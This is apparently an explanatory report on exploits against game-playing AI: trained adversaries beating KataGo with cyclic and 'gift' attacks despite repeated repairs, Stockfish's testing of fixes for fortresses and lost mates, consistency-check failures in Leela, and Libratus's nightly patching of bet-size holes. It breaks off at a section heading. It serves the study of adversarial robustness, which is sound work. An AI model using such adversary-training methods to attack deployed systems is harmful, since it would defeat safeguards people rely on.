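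The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply when KataGo used more than about 1,000. Pelrine could copy the attack only against KataGo without search, and his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The researchers suspect that the attack works only when KataGo searches enough nearby to find the gift attractive but not enough to see what follows.

After the attack was disclosed, KataGo's developer checked older networks and found that they misevaluated the same positions, so the weakness had probably gone unnoticed for some time.

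### New rings against the 2023 and 2024 networks

The other run continued training the cyclic adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues named it the continuous adversary because they kept switching its opponent to the latest version of KataGo over several months. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

This adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had removed many of the easier targets and left a narrower range that still worked. Pelrine found this adversary's attack the hardest to copy. He needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and succeeded by making his final threat to the ring look like an ordinary valuable move against something else.

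In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to its training. In repeat tests by May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

Tseng and colleagues took the cyclic adversary from 2023 and trained it against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days. They called the result the big adversary because it makes larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

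| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Games won by the attacker | Attacker's training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
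| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The big adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, a higher rate than the continuous adversary's. So KataGo was already vulnerable to these larger rings before the February repair, but the continuous adversary had not learned to exploit them as effectively. Pelrine used the larger rings to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

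The fix for the cyclic attack thus passed a repeat test but not a fresh-attack test. The fix for the gift attack has passed its repeat test, but the big adversary started from a cyclic one, so its training was unlikely to explore new kinds of gift. The fix may have removed the weakness, or the gift attack may have variants that nobody in this study searched for.

One figure in the introduction to Tseng and colleagues seems to conflict with these results. It gives a retrained adversary a 92% win rate against KataGo's repaired network, at 8% of the computation used for the defence, without stating the number of visits. The cost points to the big adversary. Its training after the original cyclic attack came to 1,448 GPU-days, and KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2024 came to 18,412:

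1,448 / 18,412 ≈ 8%

The 92% is therefore probably the big adversary's win rate at a lower visit count, which would fit with its 75% at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. If so, it doesn't show how KataGo performs at its strongest.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer responded to attacks as researchers reported them. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of attackers by alternating attack and defence themselves. They started from the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once the victim's results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary against it. AlphaStar used exploiter agents in a similar way, but trained many agents at once.

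Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and could still beat the earlier ones. But the victims rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played Go very badly.

After the ninth defence, the researchers trained one more adversary. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. (Their introduction gives 90%, again without a visit count.) They also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims, as an outsider's would not have:

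- The "atari" adversary started from the early version that did not know the cyclic attack. It found a cyclic attack anyway and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.
- The "stall" adversary started from the original cyclic adversary and learned to open the game by passing several times. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

Nine rounds of training gave the victim some protection. A new adversary trained with a moderate amount of compute could beat the final victim when the victim searched 512 visits per move, which is still a superhuman setting, but not when it searched eight times as many. Tseng and colleagues caution that one of the new adversaries might have succeeded at the higher setting with longer training, because the original cyclic adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits.

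A weak attack can make a defence look good. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims at 16 visits or more. The last adversary beat all of these victims, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on mediocre strategies. If the experiment had ended before the last adversary was trained, the victims might have seemed nearly secure.

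The successive attacks differed in the ring's position, size and contents. One adversary made a very large inner group, while the last one settled on a small diamond. This last adversary also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, so two quite different defences shared some of the same weaknesses.

This defence also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from and lost 66% of the games between them, though it was still far stronger than any human.

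### Changing the type of network

If passing information from neighbour to neighbour causes the miscounting, a different type of network might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer. They trained it from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimated that, at 32,768 visits, it was about as strong as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

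The original cyclic adversary, which had not played this program before, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program, and found this the easiest of the attacks to carry out. The researchers also built a position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning but the program, at 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%.

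Convolution therefore can't be the only cause. Wu's account may still be partly right, because a transformer that rarely sees rings could also learn a shortcut that fails on them. He had said in advance that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. This one had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would withstand the attack. They doubt that slightly more depth would help, since the program also lost to the attack on 13×13 boards, where distances are shorter.

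They also cite ResTNet, a 2024 design from another research group that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It beat a convolutional network of similar size at ordinary Go and did better on a set of cyclic positions, but was still vulnerable.

In one of the professional games, Ryan Li beat the transformer by playing the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated opening sequence. According to *Vision transformer*, the researchers' page on these games, earlier programs had also played it badly, and KataGo had overcome this by training on hand-made positions. The transformer was not trained on those positions, and the weakness came back. When Li agreed to avoid the sequence, he lost. A blind spot in Go can evidently reappear in a separate training run, even with a different type of network. Extra training seems to have worked better against the flying dagger than against the ring,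 perhaps because the flying dagger is one specific opening with far fewer variants.

### What attack and defence cost

Tseng and colleagues give two figures for the computation used by attacks, which seem to conflict because they have different denominators. New attacks took only 5% to 26% as much computation as their victims had. But over the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences.

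Each percentage is the compute used for all of the adversary's training, including that of any older adversary it started from, divided by the compute used for all of the victim's training. Most of the victim's total is the ordinary self-play that made KataGo good at Go, so the percentages compare the compute needed to beat a strong program with the compute needed to build one. They also depend on how KataGo's training compute is estimated. Wang and colleagues put the original cyclic attack at 14%, and Tseng and colleagues later put the same attack at 10% because their estimate of KataGo's compute was higher.

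The factor of 18 covers only the extra training within the nine rounds:

| Comparison | Attack, GPU-days | Defence or victim, GPU-days | Attack divided by defence or victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big adversary and the whole May 2024 network | 3,671 | 41,511 | 0.09 |
| Last adversary and the whole victim after nine rounds | 7,337 | 28,296 | 0.26 |
| Attack and defence within the nine rounds | 5,114 | 282 | 18 |

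The final victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days comprises 21,681 for the original KataGo network, about 6,330 for the adversaries it trained against and 282 (1%) for the defence training itself. Beyond training the original network, most of the compute in a programme like this would go on finding attacks to learn from.

The researchers say that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, because an adversary that no longer learns keeps playing in much the same way and the victim only needs to find a reply. In round four, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack that followed took 1,195. The researchers later thought they could have skipped about 420 GPU-days of that attack, which went to practice against half-trained victims. Without those days, the overall ratio of attack compute to defence compute would still be about 17.

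KataGo's own repairs probably used little computation as well. Suppose that 0.3% of its self-play games after December 2022 began from the added positions, and that these cost as much as other games. By May 2024 they would have used

0.003 × 18,412 ≈ 55 GPU-days

This leaves out the work of preparing the positions and, more importantly, the work of finding the attacks, which the researchers had already done. A developer who had to find the attacks alone would need resources closer to those used in the nine rounds.

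The vision transformer falls outside the range of 5% to 26%. Its adversary used 2,632 GPU-days in total, or 467% of what the victim had used. Most of that went into the original cyclic attack on KataGo, but the additional training still took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's total. These percentages are high mainly because the victim had received so little training, so they are poor evidence that transformers are harder to attack.

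A better sign of progress would be if each new attack took more computation than the last. After the first repair, Wang and colleagues needed more computation per point of win rate than for the original attack, and they thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. The later results don't show this trend. At 4,096 visits, 1,155 GPU-days of retraining the attacker produced a 47% win rate against the May 2023 network, 1,098 produced 65% against the December 2023 network, and 293 produced 75% against the May 2024 network.

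These runs are not strictly comparable, because the researchers improved their methods along the way. They also think the continuous adversary was slow partly because it happened to find an attack that was hard to refine. But if KataGo had been running out of exploitable rings, the last attack probably would not have needed the least training.

### Remedies and the developer's priorities

Tseng and colleagues suggest developing more efficient methods of attack to build the large collection of attacks that might fully protect a Go program. Their other main proposal is a training method that would let the victim generalize from a few examples. Existing methods evidently don't do this, since both KataGo and the victim from the nine rounds had trained on many variants and still lost to new ones.

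The researchers also mention training methods that maintain a varied population of opponents, which might discover something like the cyclic attack and teach the program to resist it without outside help. Another option is to let the program keep learning while people attack it. All the adversaries in these experiments trained against a victim that had stopped learning, and one that changed during the attack would be harder to exploit. These Go experiments did not test either idea.

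KataGo's developer deliberately kept the share of cyclic positions in training small, to improve the program's handling of rings while preserving its strength in normal games. Tseng and colleagues write that they were more willing than KataGo's developer to sacrifice average strength, and their victim played 18% of its games against an adversary. Stockfish's acceptance rule, like KataGo's training, gives priority to strength in normal games.

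There is no clear sign that KataGo's lighter repairs made it weaker. At 64 visits, the May 2024 network had an estimated rating of 3,967, against 3,951 for the December network. But both networks had trained on cyclic positions, and the May network had five more months of ordinary training. Measuring the repair's effect on strength would require training two otherwise identical networks, only one of them with the added positions.

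The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month. Tseng and colleagues did not test those because their attack software needed more work to run them. The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits therefore applies to a smaller network than the ones that followed.

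## Chess: which reported weaknesses get fixed, and at what price?

Stockfish's developers have fixed clear-cut bugs, such as the engine losing track of a checkmate it had already found. Vaguer weaknesses, such as its poor judgement of fortresses, have become less serious, but the developers do not seem to have published a test showing that any is gone. They judge most changes by whether Stockfish wins more games, so a repair that helps only in rare positions can easily be rejected.

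### From a report to a change

Anyone can report a weakness or propose a change to the program on GitHub, the site that hosts Stockfish's code. Volunteers' computers test a proposed change through a system called Fishtest, playing thousands of games between the changed version and the current one. Fishtest began in early 2013 and had 1,130 testers by June 2018, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* page.

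Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, describes how a change usually gets into the engine. The changed version first plays fast games, in which each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, it plays slower games, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. If it passes both tests, the contributor can ask the maintainers to include the change. They may still refuse, especially if the change adds a lot of code for a small benefit.

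Changes that simplify the code face an easier test, meant to show only that they don't make Stockfish noticeably weaker. Bug fixes can use the easier test too, but only if the developers have discussed and approved this in advance. Otherwise, according to the guide, contributors might come to prefer the easier test to the stricter one.

### How the test decides

A typical change affects Stockfish's strength by only an Elo point or two, which takes many thousands of games to detect. Fishtest therefore uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses as results come in and stops once the evidence clearly favours one.

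The hypotheses are two possible Elo gains, e0 and e1, known as the test's bounds. Fishtest keeps track of the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln [P(results | gain is e1) / P(results | gain is e0)]

The change passes if this number reaches 2.94, which is ln(0.95 / 0.05), and fails if it falls to −2.94. A change worth exactly e0 has about a 5% chance of passing, and one worth exactly e1 has about a 95% chance.

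The two versions play each opening twice with colours reversed, because some openings favour one side. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that analysing the results in pairs saves a substantial number of games. For small differences in strength, a good approximation is

LLR ≈ n × (s1 − s0) × (2s − s0 − s1) / (2v)

In this formula, n is the number of pairs, s is the changed version's average score per game, and s0 and s1 are the scores expected under e0 and e1. The variance in average score from pair to pair is v.

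### A worked example: closed positions

In a closed position, locked pawns leave the pieces little room. An engine may shuffle its pieces back and forth until the game is drawn under the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

A January 2021 patch, described in Stockfish's *Improve play for closed positions*, gave the attacking side a small bonus for keeping pawns on the board. This made Stockfish play slightly more closed positions, particularly when its evaluation put it ahead, and so increased the risk of a blockade. The patch therefore also gradually reduced the engine's evaluation as the fifty-move count rose, so that shuffling moves would score lower and the search would turn sooner to pawn moves that might open the position.

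| Test | Bounds (Elo) | Games | Won | Lost | Drawn | Estimated gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −0.25 and 1.25 | 26,184 | 2,406 | 2,252 | 21,526 | 2.0 |
| Slower | 0.25 and 1.25 | 199,768 | 7,695 | 7,191 | 184,882 | 0.9 |

In the slower test, the patched version's average score was

0.5 + (7,695 − 7,191) / (2 × 199,768) = 0.50126

One Elo point corresponds to 0.00144 points per game, so the gain in the slower test was 0.00126 / 0.00144 ≈ 0.9 Elo, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.4. The same calculation gives 2.0 Elo for the fast games, with a margin of about 1.7. A test that stops as soon as the results are good enough tends to overstate the gain a little.

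For the slower test, the log-likelihood ratio formula uses n = 99,884 pairs, s0 = 0.50036, s1 = 0.50180 and v = 0.00887. Without rounding, it gives 2.95, just above the pass mark.

The patch thus gained roughly one extra win for every 400 slower games. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* puts four fast games at about two minutes of work for one processor core and four slower games at about twelve. The two tests together therefore took

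26,184 × 0.5 + 199,768 × 3 ≈ 612,000 minutes

or about 425 days of work for a single core, which Fishtest divides among many computers.

The tests don't show that Stockfish got better at closed positions, because they measured results over whole games, and some of the gain may have come from games that never became blocked. The developers could have checked this by starting both versions from known blockades, but their account of the patch mentions only the Fishtest results.

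### Fortresses: fixed or only reduced?

Fortresses are harder for an engine, because the stronger side cannot break through however long it plays. An engine that gives too much weight to material will overvalue such a position and may steer towards it instead of a line with real winning chances.

In June 2021, Stockfish evaluated positions with either a neural network or an older hand-written function that was faster but less accurate. It used the hand-written function when one side was so far ahead in material that precision hardly seemed to matter. One side often has that large a material lead in a fortress.

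Stockfish's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker* describes a partial remedy. The engine required a certain material lead before it used the hand-written function instead of the network. It already raised this threshold when the pieces were only shuffling in a line of the search, so that it eventually switched to the network, and the patch raised it faster. The developers wanted the engine to spend less time on fortress lines and more on the critical ones, but the patch did not give it a method of recognising fortresses.

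The patch gained about 1.4 Elo over 47,872 fast games and 0.9 over 73,616 slower ones. The developers then repeated the slower test against the newest version of Stockfish and measured a gain of about 2.1 Elo over 18,264 games, with a margin of error of 1.2. This confirmed that the patch still helped after other changes to the program. Nobody reported whether Stockfish now judged particular fortresses correctly, so this was not a repeat test in the sense used for exploits.

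The slower test's bounds of 0.5 and 3.5 were in normalized Elo, which takes into account how much the results vary. About 94% of the slower games were draws, so the results varied little and a gain of 0.9 ordinary Elo was equivalent to about 3.6 normalized Elo, close to the upper bound.

Two years later the developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether, a change Stockfish lists as new in version 16.1. The Chessprogramming wiki places the removal in Stockfish 16, released on 30 June 2023. But Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023), a page on a site that tests development versions, dates the clean-up after the removal to 13 July.

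According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the old evaluation function made up about a quarter of the code but had become unimportant for the engine's strength. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo in three matches of 100,000 games each. The developers accepted this loss, about twice the closed-position patch's gain in slower games, because the removal left them with much less code to maintain.

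The removal also eliminated the fault that the June 2021 patch had worked around. But a neural network can misjudge a fortress too, and the Stockfish team was still announcing improvements in handling fortresses when version 18 came out in 2026. It credited them to refinements of the search, including "correction history", which adjusts evaluations according to patterns found during the search. Stockfish 19 has since come out, gaining up to 44 Elo over version 18.

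There is better evidence that the fortress weakness was reduced than that it was fixed. The version 18 announcement compares the engine's handling of fortresses only with that of earlier versions, and gives no count of how many it judges correctly. On the developers' published evidence, the weakness counts as changed but never retested. A repeat test could run every release on the same set of fortresses with known results, while a fresh-attack test would need people to compose new ones.

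### Why a harmless repair can fail

Suppose somebody wrote a perfect fortress detector that had no effect at all on Stockfish's average results. For a change whose true gain is e, the chance of passing a test is approximately

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + 19^((e0 + e1 − 2e) / (e1 − e0)))

In late 2025, the bounds for an ordinary change were 0 and 2 in fast games and 0.5 and 2.5 in slower ones. If e = 0, the detector would have a 5% chance of passing the fast test and a 1.2% chance of passing the slower one, so it would pass both about once in 1,700 attempts.

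Under the easier test, which uses bounds of −1.75 and 0.25, the same detector would pass each stage about 90% of the time and both stages about 81% of the time. Its chances would therefore depend mostly on whether the maintainers agreed to treat the weakness as a bug.

A real detector would probably also slow the engine down. Stockfish's *Useful data* estimates that 1% of speed is worth about 2.1 Elo in fast games and 1.4 in slower ones. A 1% slowdown would therefore lower the engine's average score in slower games by about 0.002 points per game. If the detector saved half a point each time it mattered, it would have to matter in about one game in 240 to make up for the slowdown.

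It is hard to find a well-documented case in which the developers rejected a working repair for this reason. They explain accepted changes in the project's history, but failed ones tend to leave little more than a test result. Crystal and ShashChess, variants of Stockfish whose programmers made different choices, provide some evidence of the trade-off.

Stockfish reaches great depth partly by pruning, or skipping moves that look unpromising. In the forum debate *Stockfish randomicity*, amchess (2023) argued that Crystal and his own ShashChess solve many more hard positions than Stockfish because they skip fewer moves. Another programmer, Connor McMonigle, replied that Crystal was more than 100 Elo weaker than Stockfish and only slightly better at tactical test positions. Neither gave figures for the positions solved.

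If McMonigle is right about the rating, Crystal would score at most about 36% against Stockfish, a loss of 0.14 points per game compared with an equal opponent. If each extra position it solves gained it half a point, those positions would have to change the result of more than a quarter of its games to make up for that. This is a large loss for an engine that plays matches, but it may matter much less to someone who leaves the program running overnight on one difficult position.

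amchess also complained that Fishtest's fast games favour heavy pruning, and proposed 200 long games from carefully chosen positions instead. He had run such a match twice against an engine of similar strength, and Stockfish won one and lost the other. Chance alone could easily produce this, because even if 80% of the games were draws, the margin of error would be about 20 Elo. His point about speed is more reasonable. Fishtest's "slower" games still give each side little more than a minute, although contributors may ask for longer ones if they expect a change to help more there.

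### Checkmates that the engine lost

Bugs with an objectively correct answer are easier to fix. A GitHub report of one such bug led to a repair on 1 November 2025. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) reproduces the developer's explanation.

Stockfish stores search results in a table for reuse. When a user stepped backwards through a mating sequence, the table could already contain a forced checkmate for the position. But at the start of a new search, the engine sometimes searched that position only very shallowly and overwrote the checkmate with an ordinary evaluation. The fix set a minimum search depth of one level whenever the table held a decisive result, which ruled out the shallow search.

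The developer tested both versions on 6,554 positions that contain a forced mate, with a million search steps per position. The number of mates found rose from 3,337 to 3,437. This is close to a repeat test, although the positions came from a general collection, not the original report.

The repair passed the fast test, gaining about 1.3 Elo over 134,144 games, but failed the slower one, losing 96 more games than it won out of 75,360. The slower test was designed to find gains, and the estimated loss of 0.4 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.1, was consistent with no effect. The maintainers included the repair anyway. The developer's note includes no reason for the exception, but the maintainers were evidently willing to accept a bug fix that had failed a test on Fishtest.

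Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) describes a later change to the same part of Stockfish's play. Its results on the 6,554 positions can be set beside the earlier ones:

| Version | Mates found | Shortest possible mates found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the November 2025 repair | 3,337 | 2,407 |
| After the November 2025 repair | 3,437 | 2,438 |
| Before the August 2026 change | 3,202 | 2,263 |
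| After the August 2026 change | 3,700 | 2,457 |

Between the two changes, Stockfish became worse at finding mates than it had been before the repair. Other changes to the search could have caused this, so the original bug may not have returned. Either way, an improvement can disappear during later development if the developers don't keep testing for it.

They now do this for the simplest cases. An automatic check runs Stockfish on 61 positions, 21 with a mate in one move and 40 with a mate in two, and the engine has to find them all. The August version found all 61 in two seconds, while its predecessor took 17. It also passed the easier Fishtest test at both speeds. But on another collection of 280 much longer mates, it found only 128, down from 165, although more of the mates it found were the shortest possible. The check is therefore a reliable repeat test for very short mates, but it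 doesn't guard against losing the ability to find long ones.

The developers do not seem to decide whether to fix a bug by how often it matters. In version 18 they also corrected an error they called particularly rare, in which the engine could miscount repeated positions when an unusual pawn capture and a pinned piece were involved. The rules of chess determine the correct count, so nobody had to argue about whether this was a fault.

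### Mirrored positions: fault or side effect?

Researchers have disagreed about another apparent fault. If the two players swap colours and the board is turned round to match, the new position is equivalent to the old one, so an engine should give it the same evaluation for the player to move. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tested this and similar rules on more than 40,000 positions and found non-negligible deviations in Stockfish 15 for every rule.

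*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the original code and positions and got nearly the same results. About 31% of colour-swapped pairs had evaluations that differed too much under the strictest thresholds, which could count a difference of just over a tenth of a pawn, too small to matter to most users. This fell to about 10% under the loosest thresholds, which ignored differences of up to one pawn.

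They doubted that these conditions resembled normal use. The original study had limited Stockfish to a depth of 10, or five moves by each side, and many of its positions were random. Two grandmasters and two other titled players told them that a depth of 10 was too low for any purpose.

Searching the original positions more deeply, to depth 15 or 20, increased the share of colour-swapped pairs whose evaluations disagreed. At depth 10, keeping only positions from real games reduced large disagreements from about 10% of pairs to about 1%. The researchers then searched 21,000 positions from Lichess games to depth 20. For one kind of reflection, an average of 3.4% of pairs disagreed across all the thresholds, and almost none differed by more than about a third of a pawn.

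In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the researchers always found a search depth after which Stockfish's evaluations of a position and its colour-swapped version agreed. At lower depths, the two could differ widely. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20, but gave the same player 2.17 pawns after the colours were swapped. This disagreement disappeared beyond depth 25.

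The researchers traced much of the problem to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Its search skips a line once it has found a better alternative, so the order affects what it skips. Reflecting the board changes the order in which the program lists the legal moves, and a shallow search can reach a different result. When the researchers made the orders match, 95% of the differences for random positions at depth 10 disappeared, as did 64% of those for Lichess positions.

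Martin and colleagues conclude that this is a feature of the search, not a bug. Their evidence is strong at depth 10 but weaker at depth 20, where matching the order removed only 10% of the differences for random positions and 5% for Lichess positions. If differences under 0.4 pawns count as agreement, matching the order explained about half. Most of the very large differences arose when the engine found a checkmate in one version of a position but not in the other. The researchers could not explain the remaining differences, which affected about 2% of random positions and 0.2% of Lichess positions.

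They also considered a patch that would make the order of moves the same in reflected positions, but thought it would slow the engine down without making it play better. This was their own judgement, and they found only one short discussion of the issue among Stockfish's developers and users. The behaviour therefore counts as never changed rather than as judged not worth fixing. It is also doubtful that it was an exploit, since neither study showed that a player could use it to win.

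### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that learned mainly through self-play and, like KataGo, uses a neural network to guide its search. Researchers can measure how ordinary training affects its weaknesses unusually exactly in endgames, because programmers have compiled tables of perfect play for all positions with up to seven pieces. These tables show with certainty which moves are mistakes.

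In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller used such tables to test two of Leela's networks from the same training run, an early one and a strong one from 2021. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They studied six four-piece endgames, about 20.6 million positions in all. With a search of 400 steps per move, the early network made 171,936 mistakes and the strong one made 714, or one in about 29,000 positions.

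Training had therefore removed more than 99% of these mistakes without anyone patching particular endgames. The strong network made none with three pieces on the board. Further search corrected many of the remaining mistakes, but some took a long search to correct. In one position with a rook against a pawn, Leela needed about 12,000 steps to find a winning king move. Without search, the network tended to make more errors in types of positions that were less common in the tables. This resembles the blind spots in Go, though the researchers did not check how often such positions had come up in Leela's training.

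Looking up the answer is a complete fix for positions this small, but no such table exists for a full chess position, where faults are also harder to trace. *Anatomy of a blunder* (Sadler, 2021), for example, examines a game that Leela lost to Stockfish in January 2021. Leela spent ten seconds on the losing move and examined 1.8 million positions. Sadler's own copy needed 8.4 million to detect the danger, which depended on White offering a queen for nothing. He thinks engines like Leela are especially likely to miss such sacrifices, because their networks give these moves a low probability and the search then explores them too little. He reports no fix, and a single game does not show that an opponent could exploit the weakness again.

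### Searching for new failures

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) is the closest thing to a new attack on a chess engine. The researchers looked for positions where Leela's evaluations were inconsistent, for instance where rotating the board changed the evaluation even though it shouldn't matter. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 200,000 random positions without pawns, at 400 search steps, 20% of the evaluations changed by more than 0.05, but only 0.09% changed by more than 0.5.

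Eight times as many search steps reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those that produced the largest contradictions. Against Leela at 1,600 steps, it found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling had, so random testing had made the engine look more consistent than it was. The researchers also found contradictions in Stockfish, although most of its evaluations differed little.

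Some of Leela's failures could lose it games. In a position from a master game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force mate. But Fluri and colleagues searched for bad evaluations rather than a way to beat the engine, and an opponent would still have to reach such a position from the start of a game against Leela. Their study doesn't include a repaired version of Leela, and nobody seems to have repeated the search on one.

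Nobody seems to have published an adversary trained to beat a current version of Stockfish or Leela, either. In Go, KataGo's developer added cyclic positions to its training, and Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries that beat it. Chess has many repeat tests, including the 61 mates and the large collections of positions, but few fresh-attack tests. Fishtest isn't one, because it plays Stockfish against an almost identical version of itself that is not designed to find weaknesses.

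An adversary could expose a weakness without winning. If a program much weaker than Stockfish could reliably draw by steering it into fortresses, that would be an exploit of a kind that Stockfish's developers have been trying to prevent since at least 2021.

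## Poker: repairs made overnight during a match

The best evidence that developers can fix gaps quickly comes from Libratus. During its match in January 2017, a supercomputer filled gaps in the program's strategy every night, and the same players came back each day to look for more. The players said they never found a weakness that lasted. But these gaps were unusually easy to fix, because the developers knew what kind of gap to expect and had an algorithm that could calculate a good response to each one.

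### The match

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share up to five face-up cards, and bet in up to four rounds. Four professionals, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, played Libratus at a Pittsburgh casino for 20 days. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that they lost a combined $1,766,250 in chips, which had no cash value, over 120,000 hands.

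The players had a financial incentive to find weaknesses in the agent's play. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split another $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst of the four. Chou said they shared notes every day, although competing for the second sum could have encouraged them to keep discoveries to themselves.

Kim and Les had also played Claudico, an earlier program from the same university, in 2015. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that the four humans in that match won by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands. Ganzfried, one of Claudico's developers, thought its handling of unfamiliar bet sizes was among its main faults.

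### How rounding creates a hole

A player with $20,000 in chips can choose from thousands of bets. Libratus's developers therefore calculated its basic strategy, the "blueprint", for a smaller version of the game that allowed only some bet sizes. When an opponent made a different bet in the first two rounds, Libratus usually rounded it to a nearby size and used the stored response. For example, Noam Brown, who built the program with Tuomas Sandholm, says in Card Player's *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max* that it treated an opening raise to 2.75 big blinds as a raise to 3.

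A simplified game shows how a player can profit from this. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, no more cards are coming, and a player with a hopeless hand bluffs by betting b chips. If the agent folds with probability F, the bluff earns on average

100F − b(1 − F)

The agent can make bluffing pointless by folding just often enough to bring this to zero, which means F = b / (100 + b). It should fold a third of the time to a bet of 50 and half the time to a bet of 100. Now suppose these are the only sizes in its strategy and it rounds halfway cases up. It treats a bet of 75 as 100 and folds half the time, so the bluff earns

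100 × 0.5 − 75 × 0.5 = 12.5 chips

A cleverer form of rounding solves this toy problem. Claudico chose at random between the two nearest sizes, using a formula derived from simplified poker games. If A and B are those sizes and x is the actual bet, all as fractions of the pot, the probability of choosing A is

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

This gives the agent a 43% chance of treating the bet of 75 as 50 and a 57% chance of treating it as 100. It then folds 43% of the time, which is exactly right. But in real poker the betting continues, and an agent that has misread one bet uses the wrong pot size from then on. In one hand, Claudico folded after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because its strategy assumed it had put in about 7,000. It needed to win only about 25% of the time for a call to be profitable, and it had a 33% chance against its opponent's hand.

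In a small poker game, Brown and Sandholm measured an agent's exploitability at 1.465 big blinds per hand when it rounded the opponent's bets with the best available method. Exploitability fell to 0.119 when the agent calculated a response to the actual bet instead.

### What happened each night

After each day's play, an algorithm took the bet sizes that the four players had used most in the first betting round and ranked those missing from the blueprint by how often the players had used them and how far each was from the nearest stored size. Brown told Card Player that the repairs also covered the second round. Sandholm said that the supercomputer then patched the top three missing sizes. The developers chose three because their computers could typically fix that many holes to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. Aupperlee reports in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*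 that big holes sometimes took more than a day.

For each missing bet size, the computer calculated a near-equilibrium strategy, which leaves even a perfect opponent very little to gain. It repeatedly played out the hands that could follow the bet, taking both sides, and shifted towards the actions that would have done better. One version of the calculation also let the simulated opponent choose a standard bet size, so the result did not depend on the opponent always using the new one. The other version left out the standard size, which was riskier, so Libratus used that result only against a player who chose the new size most of the time.

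If the calculation had converged by morning, the developers added the result to the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm report in the short conference paper *Libratus* that the program then used the new response for nearby bets as well. In the simplified game, adding 75 to the stored sizes makes a bluff of 75 break even. The best remaining bluff between 50 and 100 is 62.5, which the agent rounds to 75. It earns about 7 chips instead of 12.5. So the repair removes one exploit and makes its variants less profitable.

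The algorithm did not use information about how the players thought or what mistakes they made, so its repairs should work against any opponent. It also didn't measure how much money Libratus lost to each bet size. Sandholm described the holes as ones the players had "identified and exploited", but the published method considers only how often the players used a bet size and how far it was from the sizes already in the blueprint. It would have missed a poor response to a bet size that was already there.

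### Solving during play

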